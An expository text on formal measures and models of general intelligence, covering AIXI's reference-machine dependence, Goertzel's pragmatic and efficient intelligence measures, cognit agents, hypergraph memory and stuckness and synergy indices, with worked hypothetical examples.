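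A short translator between the two machines does not prevent this. Running the ordinary machine's programs on a machine with this dogmatic prior takes only 7 extra bits. The translator in the other direction has to include the forced policy, but a policy such as "do nothing" can be very short.

For an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ rounds, Leike and Hutter also built an "indifference prior". Each program on their machine starts with $m$ arbitrary bits, which the machine uses to scramble the agent's actions. Every sequence of actions then leads to the same distribution of results, so all policies are equally good and AIXI's behaviour depends on how it breaks ties. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", which stops AIXItl from taking any action. The name refers to Kurt Gödel's work on what formal systems cannot prove, which matters here because AIXItl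 trusts only bids that come with a proof.

These results also undermine the intelligence score. For any machine used to define the score, an AIXI built on some other machine scores barely above the minimum. And any computable policy, including "do nothing", scores close to the maximum when the score is defined with a machine chosen to favor it.

Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural choices, but there is no accepted definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the procedure never settles on a stable set of weights. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because the standard machine still has to be chosen.

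A more practical remedy is to make the agent explore. Meulemans and colleagues mention Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to the current weights and acts for a while as if it were true. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp also explores, and on average over time its performance approaches the best available, whatever the reference machine. But it has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap it can't escape, because no action there is better than any other.

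### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal whichever universal prior it uses, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This criterion seems to avoid weighting environments, since it compares policies one environment at a time.

Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. For example, if a rival does better than "always guess 0" in some environment, there is a first point at which the two policies act differently. We can construct a second environment that has the same history up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent guesses 0 and no reward forever if it does anything else. The rival gets less reward in this second environment,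 so it isn't at least as good everywhere.

Leike and Hutter call such constructions "buddy environments", and every policy has them, even an uncomputable one. A buddy environment needs only a finite history and a single action, so a simple program can produce it. Excluding complicated environments therefore doesn't make the criterion useful again. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, whose claims to optimality depend on the reference machine.

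### Goertzel's two measures

If a score depends on weights anyway, one can state them openly and choose them to suit the agents under study. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, had already proposed this. The aim was to describe the kind of intelligence found in people and in working AI programs, which are general up to a point but also specialised for certain surroundings and tasks. Goertzel called the first of two measures pragmatic general intelligence:

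$$\Pi(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}\nu(\mu)\sum_{g\in\mathcal G}\gamma(g,\mu)\sum_{T}\tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and $\mu$ is an environment in the set $E$. Each goal $g$ in the set $\mathcal G$ is a function that turns a stretch of history into rewards, and the agent receives its current goal as an extra input. $T$ is a stretch of time lasting $|T|$ rounds.

$\nu(\mu)$ is the weight of environment $\mu$, and $\gamma(g,\mu)$ is the weight of goal $g$ within that environment. The factor $\tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)$ is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over $|T|$ rounds and 0 if it does not. For example, two moves are too few to judge a chess player. $V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$ is the total reward the agent can expect during $T$ while it pursues $g$ in $\mu$. The sum can be infinite for some weights, in which case the measure is undefined.

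Legg and Hutter's measure has no separate $\gamma$ because it includes the reward in the environment. When goals are separate from environments, the same kitchen can count once for boiling an egg and again for cleaning the floor, and each task can have its own weight.

The other measure, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, also takes account of what the agent consumes:

$$\Pi_{\text{Eff}}(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}\nu(\mu)\sum_{g\in\mathcal G}\gamma(g,\mu)\sum_{T}\tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}\sum_{Q}\frac{\eta_{\mu,g,T}(Q)}{Q}$$

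$Q$ is a positive number that combines computing time, memory, energy and any other resources, and $\eta_{\mu,g,T}(Q)$ is the probability that the agent uses exactly $Q$ units. Resource use is a property of a particular implementation, not of the policy, so the two coin-game players in the first section, one who keeps running totals and one who recounts the whole record, have the same $\Pi$ but different $\Pi_{\text{Eff}}$.

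In a hypothetical example, a warehouse robot called Planner simulates many routes before it moves, while another, called Reflex, looks up each route in a stored table. One warehouse has fixed shelves and a weight of 0.7. In the other, which has a weight of 0.3, people keep moving the shelves. The only goal in each warehouse is to fetch the items on a list, and the only assessment period is one shift, so $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are both 1. The cost of a shift is always the same.

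| Warehouse | Weight $\nu$ | Planner: reward | Planner: cost $Q$ | Reflex: reward | Reflex: cost $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shelves | 0.7 | 0.8 | 20 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Moving shelves | 0.3 | 0.8 | 40 | 0.2 | 2 |

Without costs, Planner wins:

$$\Pi(\text{Planner})=0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.8=0.80$$
$$\Pi(\text{Reflex})=0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.2=0.69$$

Once costs count, Reflex scores about ten times as high as Planner:

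$$\Pi_{\text{Eff}}(\text{Planner})=\frac{0.56}{20}+\frac{0.24}{40}=0.034$$
$$\Pi_{\text{Eff}}(\text{Reflex})=\frac{0.63}{2}+\frac{0.06}{2}=0.345$$

Because of the division, an agent can score highly by using few resources, even if it does the task badly. Suppose a third robot drives to the same shelf whatever the list contains. It earns 0.05 in each warehouse using 0.1 units, so its efficient score is 0.5, which is higher than the score of either other robot.

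The formula also gives higher scores to agents with erratic costs. An agent that uses 1 unit in half its shifts and 99 in the rest has the same average cost as one that always uses 50. But the average of $1/Q$ is about 0.505 for the erratic agent and 0.02 for the steady one, so with equal rewards the erratic agent scores about 25 times as high. Its score would be the same even if it earned all its reward in the 99-unit shifts, because the formula averages reward and $1/Q$ separately.

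Engineers often set the required performance first, which rules out agents that use little compute but are useless. Genewein and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the amount of compute needed to reach a certain level of performance. If the warehouse owner requires an average reward of 0.75, only Planner qualifies. If 0.6 is enough, Reflex meets the requirement with far less compute. One can also report performance at every budget, as Peter Sunehag does with a measure called grasp.

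The unit of $Q$ also matters. If $Q$ is in dollars, an unchanged agent could get a better score simply because its supplier lowered the price. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score with AI models has fallen by a factor of five to ten, or even thirteen, each year since 2023. Price competition accounts for part of this fall.

In the 2021 review, Goertzel suggests treating cost as another objective instead of a divisor. An agent then counts as inferior only if another does at least as well on both reward and cost, and better on one of them. This is Pareto optimality again, but it is no longer trivial because it compares agents on two totals instead of on every computable environment separately. A robot with Planner's costs and Reflex's rewards would be inferior to both. Planner and Reflex would remain unranked until somebody decided how much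 reward a unit of computation is worth.

The same review measures breadth separately, as the entropy of the shares of an agent's efficient score that come from each environment and goal. Entropy is higher when the shares are more even. With two environments, the maximum is 1 bit. Reflex gets 0.43 bits, since nearly all its score comes from the fixed shelves, and Planner gets 0.67. The robot that always visits the same shelf gets 0.88, because it is about equally bad in both environments. The measure therefore distinguishes specialists from generalists only among agents that are already competent.

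### The embodied communication prior

Both formulas leave $\nu$ and $\gamma$ unspecified. Goertzel (2009), in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, had proposed one way to choose them, the embodied communication prior. It gives more weight to simpler environments and goals, and measures simplicity by how easily members of a community of agents with bodies can communicate them to one another.

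The embodied communication prior can be very different from the universal prior. A program that simulates movement in three dimensions needs only a few more bits to do so in seventeen, so the universal prior gives the two worlds similar weights. But people cannot point at anything in seventeen dimensions or show a child how to walk around there, so the embodied communication prior would give such a world very little weight. The reverse is true of tying a shoelace, because a full description of the movements is long but one person can show another in a minute.

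Goertzel and Monroe defend this choice by arguing that human intelligence evolved largely because humans had to deal with one another in surroundings they could all perceive and act in. A mind with finite resources is bound to be better at some things than at others, and on this account the human mind is best at what such a community needs.

Goertzel also wanted to derive an architecture from the prior, and with some further assumptions about the statistics of communicated knowledge, arrives at a mind with distinct but interacting systems for different kinds of knowledge: skills, facts, perceptions and remembered episodes, what deserves attention, and goals. If the derivation works, the theory need not assume these memory systems, because they follow from a description of the world. The derivation is an instance of what Goertzel calls mind-world correspondence, the idea that a mind with limited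 resources must share many of the patterns of its environment.

However, the argument depends heavily on the further assumptions. Ease of communication alone does not imply that facts and skills need separate stores, since a single store could hold both. The prior also starts from a community with particular bodies and senses. If that community is human, a finding that human-like memories score well would not be surprising, and we could infer little from it about a bounded agent that lives alone or exchanges data directly with copies of itself.

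### From scores to designs

Neither of Goertzel's measures identifies the designs that score well. The calculation for the warehouse robots used only their rewards and costs, so a robot that worked from a table would have scored the same as Planner if its rewards and costs were the same. The calculation also doesn't show whether a robot with a table for the fixed shelves and a planner for the rest would beat both robots. To find out, somebody has to build that robot or prove something about it. Searching all programs for the highest $\Pi_{\text{Eff}}$ would take an infeasible amount of computing time, as AIXItl does.

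A measure of intelligence need not identify which architectures work best, but researchers need one to test claims about them. Once $\nu$, $\gamma$ and the unit of $Q$ are fixed, one could prove or refute the claim that agents with separate memories for facts and skills score higher than agents with a single memory. Goertzel's 2017 claim concerns agents that are generally intelligent with limited computing power. A theorem about architecture would need a definite meaning for that phrase, and $\Pi_{\text{Eff}}$ provides one.

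But someone still has to choose the distributions, and that choice can reverse the ranking even when costs are ignored. If the fixed shelves have a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.7, Reflex scores 0.83 without costs and Planner still scores 0.80. Goertzel and Monroe concede that the approach always "depends on who is defining the complexity measure".

Hibbard suggests restricting the choice by writing the environments in an ordinary programming language that works with numbers, as descriptions of the physical world do. He would also set upper and lower limits on their length, so that the score depends on many environments. *A Definition of AGI* instead uses human cognition as the standard. That is reasonable for comparing machines with people, but a theory of all bounded agents needs a wider range of tasks.

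Goertzel and Monroe also raise a doubt that applies whichever distribution is chosen. They suggest that much of intelligence may consist in finding the right language for modelling reality and the right way to measure complexity, after which the rest is "mathematical crunching". Anyone who fixes $\nu$ and $\gamma$ in advance has already done that part for the agent, so the score measures only the rest.

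## Cognit agents: atomic cognitions acting on a memory

Goertzel's efficient measure penalizes an agent for the resources it uses, but the total $Q$ doesn't show how the agent used them. The cognit agent of the 2017 paper is meant to show this by replacing the bare function $\pi$ with a memory and a set of interacting thoughts.

### From goals to cognits

Goertzel builds the cognit agent by adding parts to the generic agent one at a time. The first is the current goal, which the agent receives as an extra input, as in the measures of the previous section.

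The agent then gets a memory of finite size, and internal actions that change what the memory holds. This memory is a restriction, because the generic agent could use its entire history, whereas an agent with a full memory has to forget one thing to store another. The agent picks its internal actions by a rule that the model still leaves unspecified, just as it picks its external actions by $\pi$.

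Goertzel had taken these steps by 2010. The 2017 model adds a fixed set of cognits, $c_1, c_2$ and so on. They are atomic, meaning the model does not divide them into parts. The memory now holds observations, actions, rewards, goals and cognits, and when a cognit becomes active, it acts on the other items. In the 2021 review, Goertzel credits a similar picture to the philosopher Charles Peirce, who described the mind as an associative memory in which every idea keeps acting on the ideas connected with it.

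### What an active cognit does

In principle, an active cognit acts on everything else in the memory, though for most items nothing happens. Its action on an item $x$ can have four effects:

- It deletes $x$.
- It creates a new cognit, which then stays in the memory.
- If $x$ is an action, it executes $x$.
- If $x$ is a cognit, it activates $x$.

A hypothetical agent that looks after a house plant uses all four. Its memory always holds the action "water", the latest soil reading ("dry" or "wet"), the current goal, and the cognits Look, Weigh and Clear. Two more cognits, Thirsty and Pour, come and go. The cognits have these effects and no others:

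- Look creates Thirsty if the reading is "dry", and activates Weigh.
- Weigh creates Pour if the goal is "keep the soil moist", and activates Thirsty if it is in the memory.
- Thirsty activates Pour if it is in the memory.
- Pour executes "water" and activates Clear.
- Clear deletes Thirsty and Pour.

Suppose Look becomes active every morning, just after the soil reading. On a dry morning, with the goal of keeping the soil moist, the agent goes through five steps:

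| Step | Active cognit | Effects | Temporary cognits afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look | Creates Thirsty, activates Weigh | Thirsty |
| 2 | Weigh | Creates Pour, activates Thirsty | Thirsty, Pour |
| 3 | Thirsty | Activates Pour | Thirsty, Pour |
| 4 | Pour | Executes "water", activates Clear | Thirsty, Pour |
| 5 | Clear | Deletes Thirsty and Pour | None |

If the goal is "let the soil dry out", Weigh doesn't create Pour, so Thirsty has nothing to activate and the agent doesn't water the plant. But Clear never becomes active, so Thirsty stays in the memory. If the goal changes back to "keep the soil moist" the next morning and the soil is now wet, Weigh creates Pour and activates the old Thirsty, and the agent waters the plant anyway. This seems inexplicable from the agent's behavior alone, but anyone who can inspect the memory will find the leftover Thirsty that caused it.

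None of the four effects can make Look active in the morning, because each needs a cognit that is already active. Every cognit agent needs some rule to start it off, which the basic model does not specify. An agent with thousands of cognits also needs a way to choose among them, which Goertzel adds only in later, more specific models.

### Thinking as part of the history

With goals and cognits included, the history becomes

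$$c_1\,a_1\,o_1\,g_1\,r_1\,c_2\,a_2\,o_2\,g_2\,r_2\ldots$$

where $g$ is a goal and the entry $c$ records which cognit became active in that round. Any entry may be empty. The plant agent's dry morning takes up five rounds, with Look, Weigh, Thirsty, Pour and Clear as the cognit entries. The action entry is empty except in the fourth round, when it is "water".

Thinking therefore takes time, and the world can change in the meantime. If it starts to rain on the plant in the third round, the agent still waters it in the fourth, because neither Thirsty nor Pour responds to a new reading.

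Goertzel also gives a version in which several cognits can become active in the same round, so that round 1 begins with a list $c_{11}\ldots c_{1k}$. This would not speed up the plant agent, since each of its steps depends on the one before, but an agent with ten plants could deal with all of them at once. If one cognit deletes an item in the same round that another activates it, the result depends on which acts first, and the notation doesn't specify the order.

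### Cognits as an algebra

Goertzel writes the creation of a cognit as a product:

$$c_i * x = c_j$$

For the plant agent, Look $*$ dry $=$ Thirsty. The product describes only creation, so deletion, execution and activation need rules of their own.

This kind of product goes back to Goertzel's *Chaotic Logic* (1994), which defines a "self-generating system" as a collection of components that act on one another to produce new components. In each step, every component acts on every component, including itself. A transformation rule, which may include random errors, then alters the results, and the altered results replace the old collection.

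One of the book's examples has three components, $f$, $g$ and $h$, with the following products:

$$f*f=g\qquad f*g=f\qquad g*f=h\qquad g*g=g\qquad h*f=g$$

The order matters, since $f*g$ is $f$ but $g*f$ is $h$. The brackets also matter, since $(f*f)*f=g*f=h$, while $f*(f*f)=f*g=f$. If the transformation rule changes nothing, a system that starts with $f$ and $g$ produces all three components in one step and keeps them forever. A system that starts with $f$ alone turns into $g$ and stays $g$.

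A cognit agent is less uniform because only its active cognits act, old items stay in memory until something deletes them, and observations and goals keep arriving from outside.

Goertzel developed self-generating systems in *Chaotic Logic* partly in reply to George Kampis. Kampis had argued that no computer program can simulate systems whose parts build new parts, such as a soup of organic molecules. Goertzel answered that a computer that makes random errors could in principle produce any such part. If this is right, a mind made of interacting ideas needs no special kind of computation, and the ordinary limits on time and memory apply to it.

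The algebra also depends on whether the memory can hold several copies of the same cognit. If it can, the memory is a multiset, which records the number of copies. Otherwise it is a set, and creating a cognit that is already there changes nothing.

The plant agent behaves differently depending on whether its memory is a set or a multiset. On a wet morning, Weigh creates Pour, but there is no Thirsty to activate it, so Pour stays in the memory. On the next dry morning, Weigh creates Pour again. The agent then waters the plant once if the memory is a set, but twice if it is a multiset, because Thirsty activates both copies of Pour, and after a week of rain it would activate eight.

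Counts can also be useful, for example to record how often the agent has reached the same conclusion. Goertzel's *From Complexity to Creativity* (1997) writes a memory with three copies of $A$, two of $B$ and four of $C$ as $3A+2B+4C$. When everything in it acts on everything, the result is

$$(3A+2B+4C)*(3A+2B+4C)$$

which includes twelve copies of $A*C$, because each of the three $A$s acts on each of the four $C$s. The numbers can grow explosively. If $A*A=A$, two copies of $A$ become 4, then 16, 256 and 65,536, and no finite memory can hold them for long. The 1997 book allows negative copies, called antimagicians, that cancel ordinary ones. The 2017 paper counts only in whole numbers from zero up, so deletion has to remain a separate rule.

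### Finding one item among 1,024

Suppose two agents each store the same 1,024 names and telephone numbers, and have to find the number for a given name. One scans its list from the beginning until it finds the name, which takes about 512 activations on average if every name is equally likely to come up. The other keeps an alphabetical index and repeatedly discards the half that can't contain the name, leaving one candidate after ten halvings.

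With unlimited time, both agents give the same answers, so they have the same policy $\pi$. With a limit of 20 activations per action, the index agent still answers every question, while the scanning agent succeeds only if the name is among the first 20 on its list, which happens about 2 per cent of the time.

The gap widens as the memory grows. Doubling the list doubles the average scan but adds only one halving to an index search, so 20 activations are enough for an index of 1,048,576 names. Building an index of 1,024 names requires sorting them, which takes roughly 10,000 comparisons. The index then saves about 500 per question, so the savings make up for the sorting after some twenty questions.

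These figures are correct only if each activation examines one item. But in Goertzel's definition, an active cognit acts on the whole memory. A cognit that activates the matching name and leaves the rest unchanged would therefore find the answer in one activation, without an index, however long the list is. On an ordinary computer, that activation would require up to 1,024 comparisons. Special hardware can make them all at once, but it needs a comparison circuit for every item.

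A count of activations therefore measures computation only once the theorist has limited how much work an activation may do. The cognit model sets no such limit. It bounds the size of the memory, but not the number of activations between actions. Goertzel's next model helps somewhat, because in its hypergraph memory many of a cognit's effects reach only the items linked to it.

### Is memory part of the agent or the environment?

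Goertzel concedes that the generic model can already represent memory if one counts it as part of the environment. Storing something is then an external action, and recalling it is an observation. He rejects this approach as "unnecessarily artificial" but does not argue that it is wrong, and other researchers have found it useful.

In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling describe a cart that shuttles between a loading point and an unloading point but cannot sense whether it is loaded. Halfway along the track, everything looks the same in both directions, so a rule that uses only the current observation cannot determine which way the cart should go. They add one bit of external memory that the cart can observe and change. The cart sets the bit when it unloads, clears it when it loads, and uses it to choose a direction.

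If changing the external bit is a separate action, each change takes a time step. If the cart can change its memory while it moves, a change takes no extra time, but every movement needs a separate version for each possible state of the memory. With ten bits, two movements would become 2,048 actions. Peshkin and colleagues usually prefer separate actions because they keep the problem smaller. Either way, a theorist can count the extra time steps or actions that memory requires without placing the memory inside the agent.

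*The act of remembering* (2020) generalises the idea to a "memory-augmented environment", which is the original environment plus a memory module. The module's definition includes the memory's possible states and how the agent can change the memory. So a theorist who moves memory outside the agent still has to specify much of what Goertzel specifies within the agent.

One can also place the entire agent in the environment. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, treat an agent as a finite region of a world that can carry out any computation. One such world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. They proved that if the region is affected only through its inputs, it is equivalent to a policy with an internal state that observes part of its environment.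 One can therefore use whichever description is more convenient for these agents.

Lewandowski and colleagues also proved that an agent's size limits its "interactivity", a measure of how well it can keep producing behaviour that is complex but predictable from its own experience. The theorem does not assume cognits. However, interactivity is an unusual goal, and the theorem does not bound how much reward an agent can earn from an ordinary task.

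Others think the separation of agent and environment is artificial. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring compare it to dualism, the philosophical view that the mind is separate from the physical world. A real agent's memory is a physical object that something other than the agent can alter.

Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, proved several results about such alterations. In one of their environments, the agent's memory returns to the same state after each unrewarded action. From the third round on, the agent gets a reward only if its action differs from the one it took in the second. A deterministic agent repeats its action whenever its memory is the same, so it never earns a reward. An agent that chooses between two actions by tossing a coin earns a reward about half the time.

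An agent can sometimes detect a false memory, for instance if the record contains an action it would never have taken. But an environment can repeatedly let a true record build up, cut off the last part and change one observation, without leaving such a clue. Unlimited computing power does not solve this problem. These theorems are about whether an agent can trust its memory, not how much computation its thinking requires, but they show that treating memory as part of the environment can have substantive consequences.

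The amount of memory an agent appears to need also depends on where one draws the boundary around it. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some other observation came earlier. A folded page corner, for example, shows that the reader has already seen the page unfolded. The paper proves that a history containing an artifact can be shortened by at least one observation without losing any information about the next observation.

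In experiments by Martin and colleagues, simple learning agents had to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. An agent with 16 adjustable weights per action that could see the shortest path earned more reward than one with 64 weights per action that saw no path. This comparison overstates the role of memory, because the experimenters drew the path, which also gave the agent information about a route it had never taken. In another experiment, the agent left the path as it moved, and they report that this trail was enough to reduce the internal capacity it needed. A theory that counts only what is inside the agent would attribute to the agent a reduction that its surroundings made possible.

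### A policy with a clock

A defender of the generic model can also object that the difference between scanning and using an index is already visible from outside. The two agents have different policies if each clock tick counts as a round and an agent's action is empty while it computes. When the name is last on the list, the scanning agent is silent for 1,024 ticks and the index agent for ten. Some policy reproduces the actions and delays of any cognit agent in this way, so the cognit model can't express any behaviour that the generic model can't.

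Its advantage is that it can explain the delays and predict how they would change. A policy with a clock is in effect a table of responses and waiting times, and the table for 1,024 names gives no basis for predicting the delay for 2,048. Someone who knows the procedure can calculate that delay. They can also calculate that the scanning agent would need to check 52 names at once to finish within 20 rounds, with about the same total number of comparisons.

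Two agents can even have the same policy with a clock and still differ in a way that matters to an engineer. Suppose the index agent finds each answer in ten ticks, then idles until the scanning agent would have answered. The two agents look identical from outside, but removing the pause would make the index agent far faster.

An ordinary program with a count of its steps supports the same predictions without cognits, and computer scientists routinely compare search methods this way. The example shows that a theory of how much computation a procedure takes needs some description of the procedure, which is also the starting point for theories that look for the best program on a given machine. Cognits don't restrict the kind of agent much until somebody specifies what they are and what they do. Goertzel presents the cognit agent as a model of "a particular kind of intelligent agent", but he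 also notes that in the hypergraph version, creating new cognits is enough to run any program.

### The missing theorem

The 2017 paper proves no theorem about how well cognit agents perform, such as one on how much reward an agent can earn with a memory of a given size or a given number of activations. Its three conjectures concern the cognitive processes of the more specific models that follow.

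*From Complexity to Creativity* indicates what a result might look like. It applies a discovery by the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi to systems in which each component has the same small chance of affecting any other. A large random network consists of small, separate pieces until the average number of links per component passes one, when a large part of the network suddenly joins up. Goertzel suggests that useful systems stay fairly close to this threshold, because a change dies out too quickly below it and spreads out of control far above it.

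A similar calculation gives a cost for cognits. Suppose each active cognit activates $c$ others on average, independently of what has happened before. If $c$ is below one, a chain that starts with one cognit has an expected length of

$$1+c+c^2+\ldots=\frac{1}{1-c}$$

activations. This is 10 if $c$ is 0.9 and 20 if $c$ is 0.95. If $c$ is one or more, the sum has no limit. The formula derives a computing cost from the way cognits are connected, which is the kind of statement Goertzel's claim calls for. But the links in a useful memory are not random, and a chain of thought that ends in time can still end in the wrong action.

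*From Complexity to Creativity* (1997) says that practical insight from its algebra was still "more a vision than a reality". It also says that universal algebra, the general study of algebraic systems, is too abstract to support conclusions about any particular complex system. The same objection applies to the cognit algebra of 2017 until someone uses it to prove what a particular agent can achieve within a particular computational budget.

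## How subprocesses choose what to think about and help each other

To give the cognit agent a rule for choosing its next cognit, Goertzel adds assumptions about its memory, then about the language in which it stores knowledge, and finally about the processes that act on that knowledge.

### A memory of nodes and links

The hypergraph agent stores everything as labelled nodes and links, both of which Goertzel calls Atoms. For example, "Ana gave the basil to Sam" is stored as a single link joining Ana, the basil and Sam. An ordinary network would need an extra node for the gift and three links connecting it to Ana, the basil and Sam. An Atom's label gives its type and may include numbers, such as a probability. In this agent, a cognit is an Atom or a group of Atoms.

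An active cognit's label and links determine what it creates, activates or removes. It can also reactivate the cognit that activated it, as a subroutine returns to the program that called it, so the memory can hold programs as well as facts. Alternatively, the agent can treat the cognit as a pattern, search the entire memory for matches and store what it finds.

Links also limit how much work an activation takes. If the average Atom has 12 links, activating its neighbours takes about 12 operations, whether the memory holds a thousand Atoms or a billion. Pattern search takes far more computation. A pattern with three blanks has a billion possible fillings in a memory of 1,000 nodes. Good indexes eliminate most of them, but no known method is fast for every pattern. The model doesn't specify how much computation these searches take, so a theorist who wants to prove something about it has to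 add that assumption.

### A language that covers the agent's own past

The "rich" hypergraph agent has labels for variables, functions, logical connectives, probabilistic implications, and lapses of time. If the plant agent from the previous section ran a greenhouse, it could store the rule "if a plant has yellow leaves and wet soil, its roots are rotting, with probability 0.7", where "a plant" is a variable that matches any plant in the memory. Labels for creating and removing Atoms let the agent store its methods of reasoning in the same form, so one method can examine or change another.

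The memory can also hold records of its own earlier states, such as that a certain link existed at 17:00 on a certain day. From enough of these records, the agent can learn rules about its own thinking, such as that a memory containing one pattern has a 0.6 probability of containing a second pattern ten seconds later. A theorist can then describe any process, however it works inside, by the changes it makes to the memory and the probability of each.

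No finite agent can keep a complete record. Copying a memory of a million Atoms once a second would add 86 billion entries a day. Goertzel separates the system, which is the agent's own hypergraph, from the "meta-system", a much larger hypergraph of actual and hypothetical information about the agent. The agent does not need to store the meta-system, but some definitions below depend on it, so the agent may be unable to calculate the quantities they define.

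Goertzel calls the rich language essentially a minimal version of OpenCog, a software platform that stores its knowledge in a large hypergraph called the Atomspace. But OpenCog runs some of its processes as ordinary software outside the Atomspace, mainly because this is more efficient and more convenient for developers. The model leaves out these shortcuts, which is awkward for a theory of limited computation because engineers took them to save computation.

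### Choosing the next step from experience

Goertzel treats inference, pattern mining and the other subprocesses as sets of rewrite rules. Each rule has an input pattern and an output pattern. When the input pattern matches part of the memory, the rule produces the output and calculates the output's numbers from the input's. For instance, a deduction rule can match "basil is a herb" and "herbs need light" and add "basil needs light", with a probability that depends on the probabilities of the first two statements.

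The first of the paper's three conjectures is about these rules. Leaving the numbers aside, Goertzel proposes that most operations in human-like thought either merge two nodes into one that keeps the links of both, or split one node into two that divide its links. For example, realising that "the plant by the door" is "Sam's basil" would merge two nodes. Deduction fits less obviously, since it adds a link between nodes that stay separate.

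Each process also needs a controller that decides which rule to apply next, and where. In the PGMC agent (the initials stand for Probabilistic Growth and Mining of Combinations), every controller follows the same general procedure:

1. Find patterns in the current state that also occur in the remembered history.
2. For each step the process could take, use the history to estimate how likely it is to bring the agent closer to its goals.
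3. Pick a step, either the one with the best estimate or one drawn at random, with better steps more likely.

Suppose the greenhouse agent finds a plant with yellow leaves in wet soil. It remembers 40 similar cases in which it reasoned about the roots, 28 of which ended in a diagnosis, and another 20 in which it worked through a list of pests, 6 of which ended in a diagnosis. The estimated success rates are 0.7 and 0.3, so a controller that picks in proportion to them will choose the roots 70 per cent of the time. It will choose the pest list the other 30 per cent of the time, which keeps that estimate up to date.

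A controller is a policy like the $\pi$ of the generic model, except that its actions are steps of thought. It chooses well only if the current problem resembles remembered ones, so the PGMC agent depends on an assumption about the environment as well as on its architecture. Searching the history can take more time than it saves, and the model has no rule for when to stop searching.

### When a process is stuck

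Goertzel calls a process stuck if its controller finds no likely and well-supported step to a state that meets the agent's goals significantly better. The process's best option may then be to do nothing, or to give some of its computing time and memory to another process.

The formal definition considers every pattern $P$ that might appear in the near future and assigns it four numbers between 0 and 1:

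- $g$ is how well the possible futures that contain $P$ meet the agent's goals, on average.
- $c$ is the confidence in $g$.
- $e$ is the controller's estimate of the chance that its process will bring about $P$, given a certain amount of resources for making the choice.
- $d$ is the confidence in $e$.

In simplified notation, stuckness is one minus the largest product of the four:

$$\text{stuckness}=1-\max_P\,(g\times c\times e\times d)$$

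For the yellow leaves, let $P$ be "the memory contains the right diagnosis", and suppose there are three possible futures. The first has a probability of 0.5, contains $P$ and meets the agent's goals to a degree of 0.9. The second has a probability of 0.25, contains $P$ and meets the goals to a degree of 0.6. The third does not contain $P$, so it does not count towards $g$:

$$g=\frac{0.5\times0.9+0.25\times0.6}{0.5+0.25}=0.8$$

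Let $e$ be 0.7, from the 28 successes in 40 cases, and let both confidences be 0.9. Then

$$0.8\times0.9\times0.7\times0.9\approx0.45$$

and if no other pattern has a larger product, the stuckness is 0.55. Multiplying four numbers gives high stuckness even when each of them is fairly good. Four values of 0.8 give a stuckness of 0.59, and four values of 0.9 still give 0.34.

The verbal definition requires a state that is *better* than the present one, but the formula uses the level of goal achievement rather than the improvement. Suppose a greenhouse is in such good condition that its near futures meet the goals to a degree of 0.9 on average, whatever the agent does. All these futures contain the trivial pattern "the memory is not empty", which every process is certain to bring about. With full confidence in both estimates, no process has a stuckness above 0.1, even if none has anything useful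 to do. Replacing $g$ with the gain over the present state would fix this.

The confidence $c$ has a similar problem. Goertzel describes it as a measure of the amount of evidence, but the formula calculates it from how likely $P$ is to appear in the near future. A rare pattern therefore gets a low $c$ even if the agent has thousands of records of it.

A third difficulty is that $e$ is the controller's own estimate. If the controller always overestimates a process's chances, that process may never count as stuck, however little it achieves. The agent could correct this by comparing past estimates with what happened next, if it stored both.

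### The synergy index

The idea of cognitive synergy is older than the formal model. In *Cognitive Synergy Between Procedural and Declarative Learning*, Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues (2011) hypothesized that mutual help between processes tied to different types of memory may be a foundation for advanced general intelligence. They reasoned that each kind of learning faces its own combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities to search multiplies with every step, and that a different kind of learning can sometimes avoid it.

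The 2017 model makes this more precise. Two processes have synergy if, in many situations, exactly one of them is stuck. To measure it, Goertzel divides the stuckness scale into bands. For each band $I$, let $p_I$ be the probability that exactly one of the two processes has a stuckness in that band, and let $w_I$ be the weight of the band. The synergy index is the weighted average

$$\text{synergy}=\frac{\sum_I w_I\,p_I}{\sum_I w_I}$$

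Goertzel takes the probabilities from a special calculus for graphs of the agent's state changes, but a simple count is enough for an example. Suppose the greenhouse agent meets six equally likely situations, with these values of stuckness for two of its processes:

| Situation | Logic | Program learning |
|---|---|---|
| Wilting seedlings | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| New pump schedule | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Aphids | 0.1 | 0.8 |
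| Empty water tank | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Unknown mould | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Heatwave | 0.6 | 0.9 |

With two bands that meet at 0.5, one process is in the upper band and the other is in the lower band in the first three situations. Each band has a probability of 3/6, so the index is 0.50 regardless of the weights.

With four bands of equal width, the number of situations in which exactly one process is in a given band is two for the lowest band, one for the second, one for the third and four for the highest. Weighting the bands equally gives an index of 0.33, while putting all the weight on the highest band gives 0.67. The heatwave now counts towards synergy, even though both processes have a stuckness above 0.5, because their values, 0.6 and 0.9, are in different bands.

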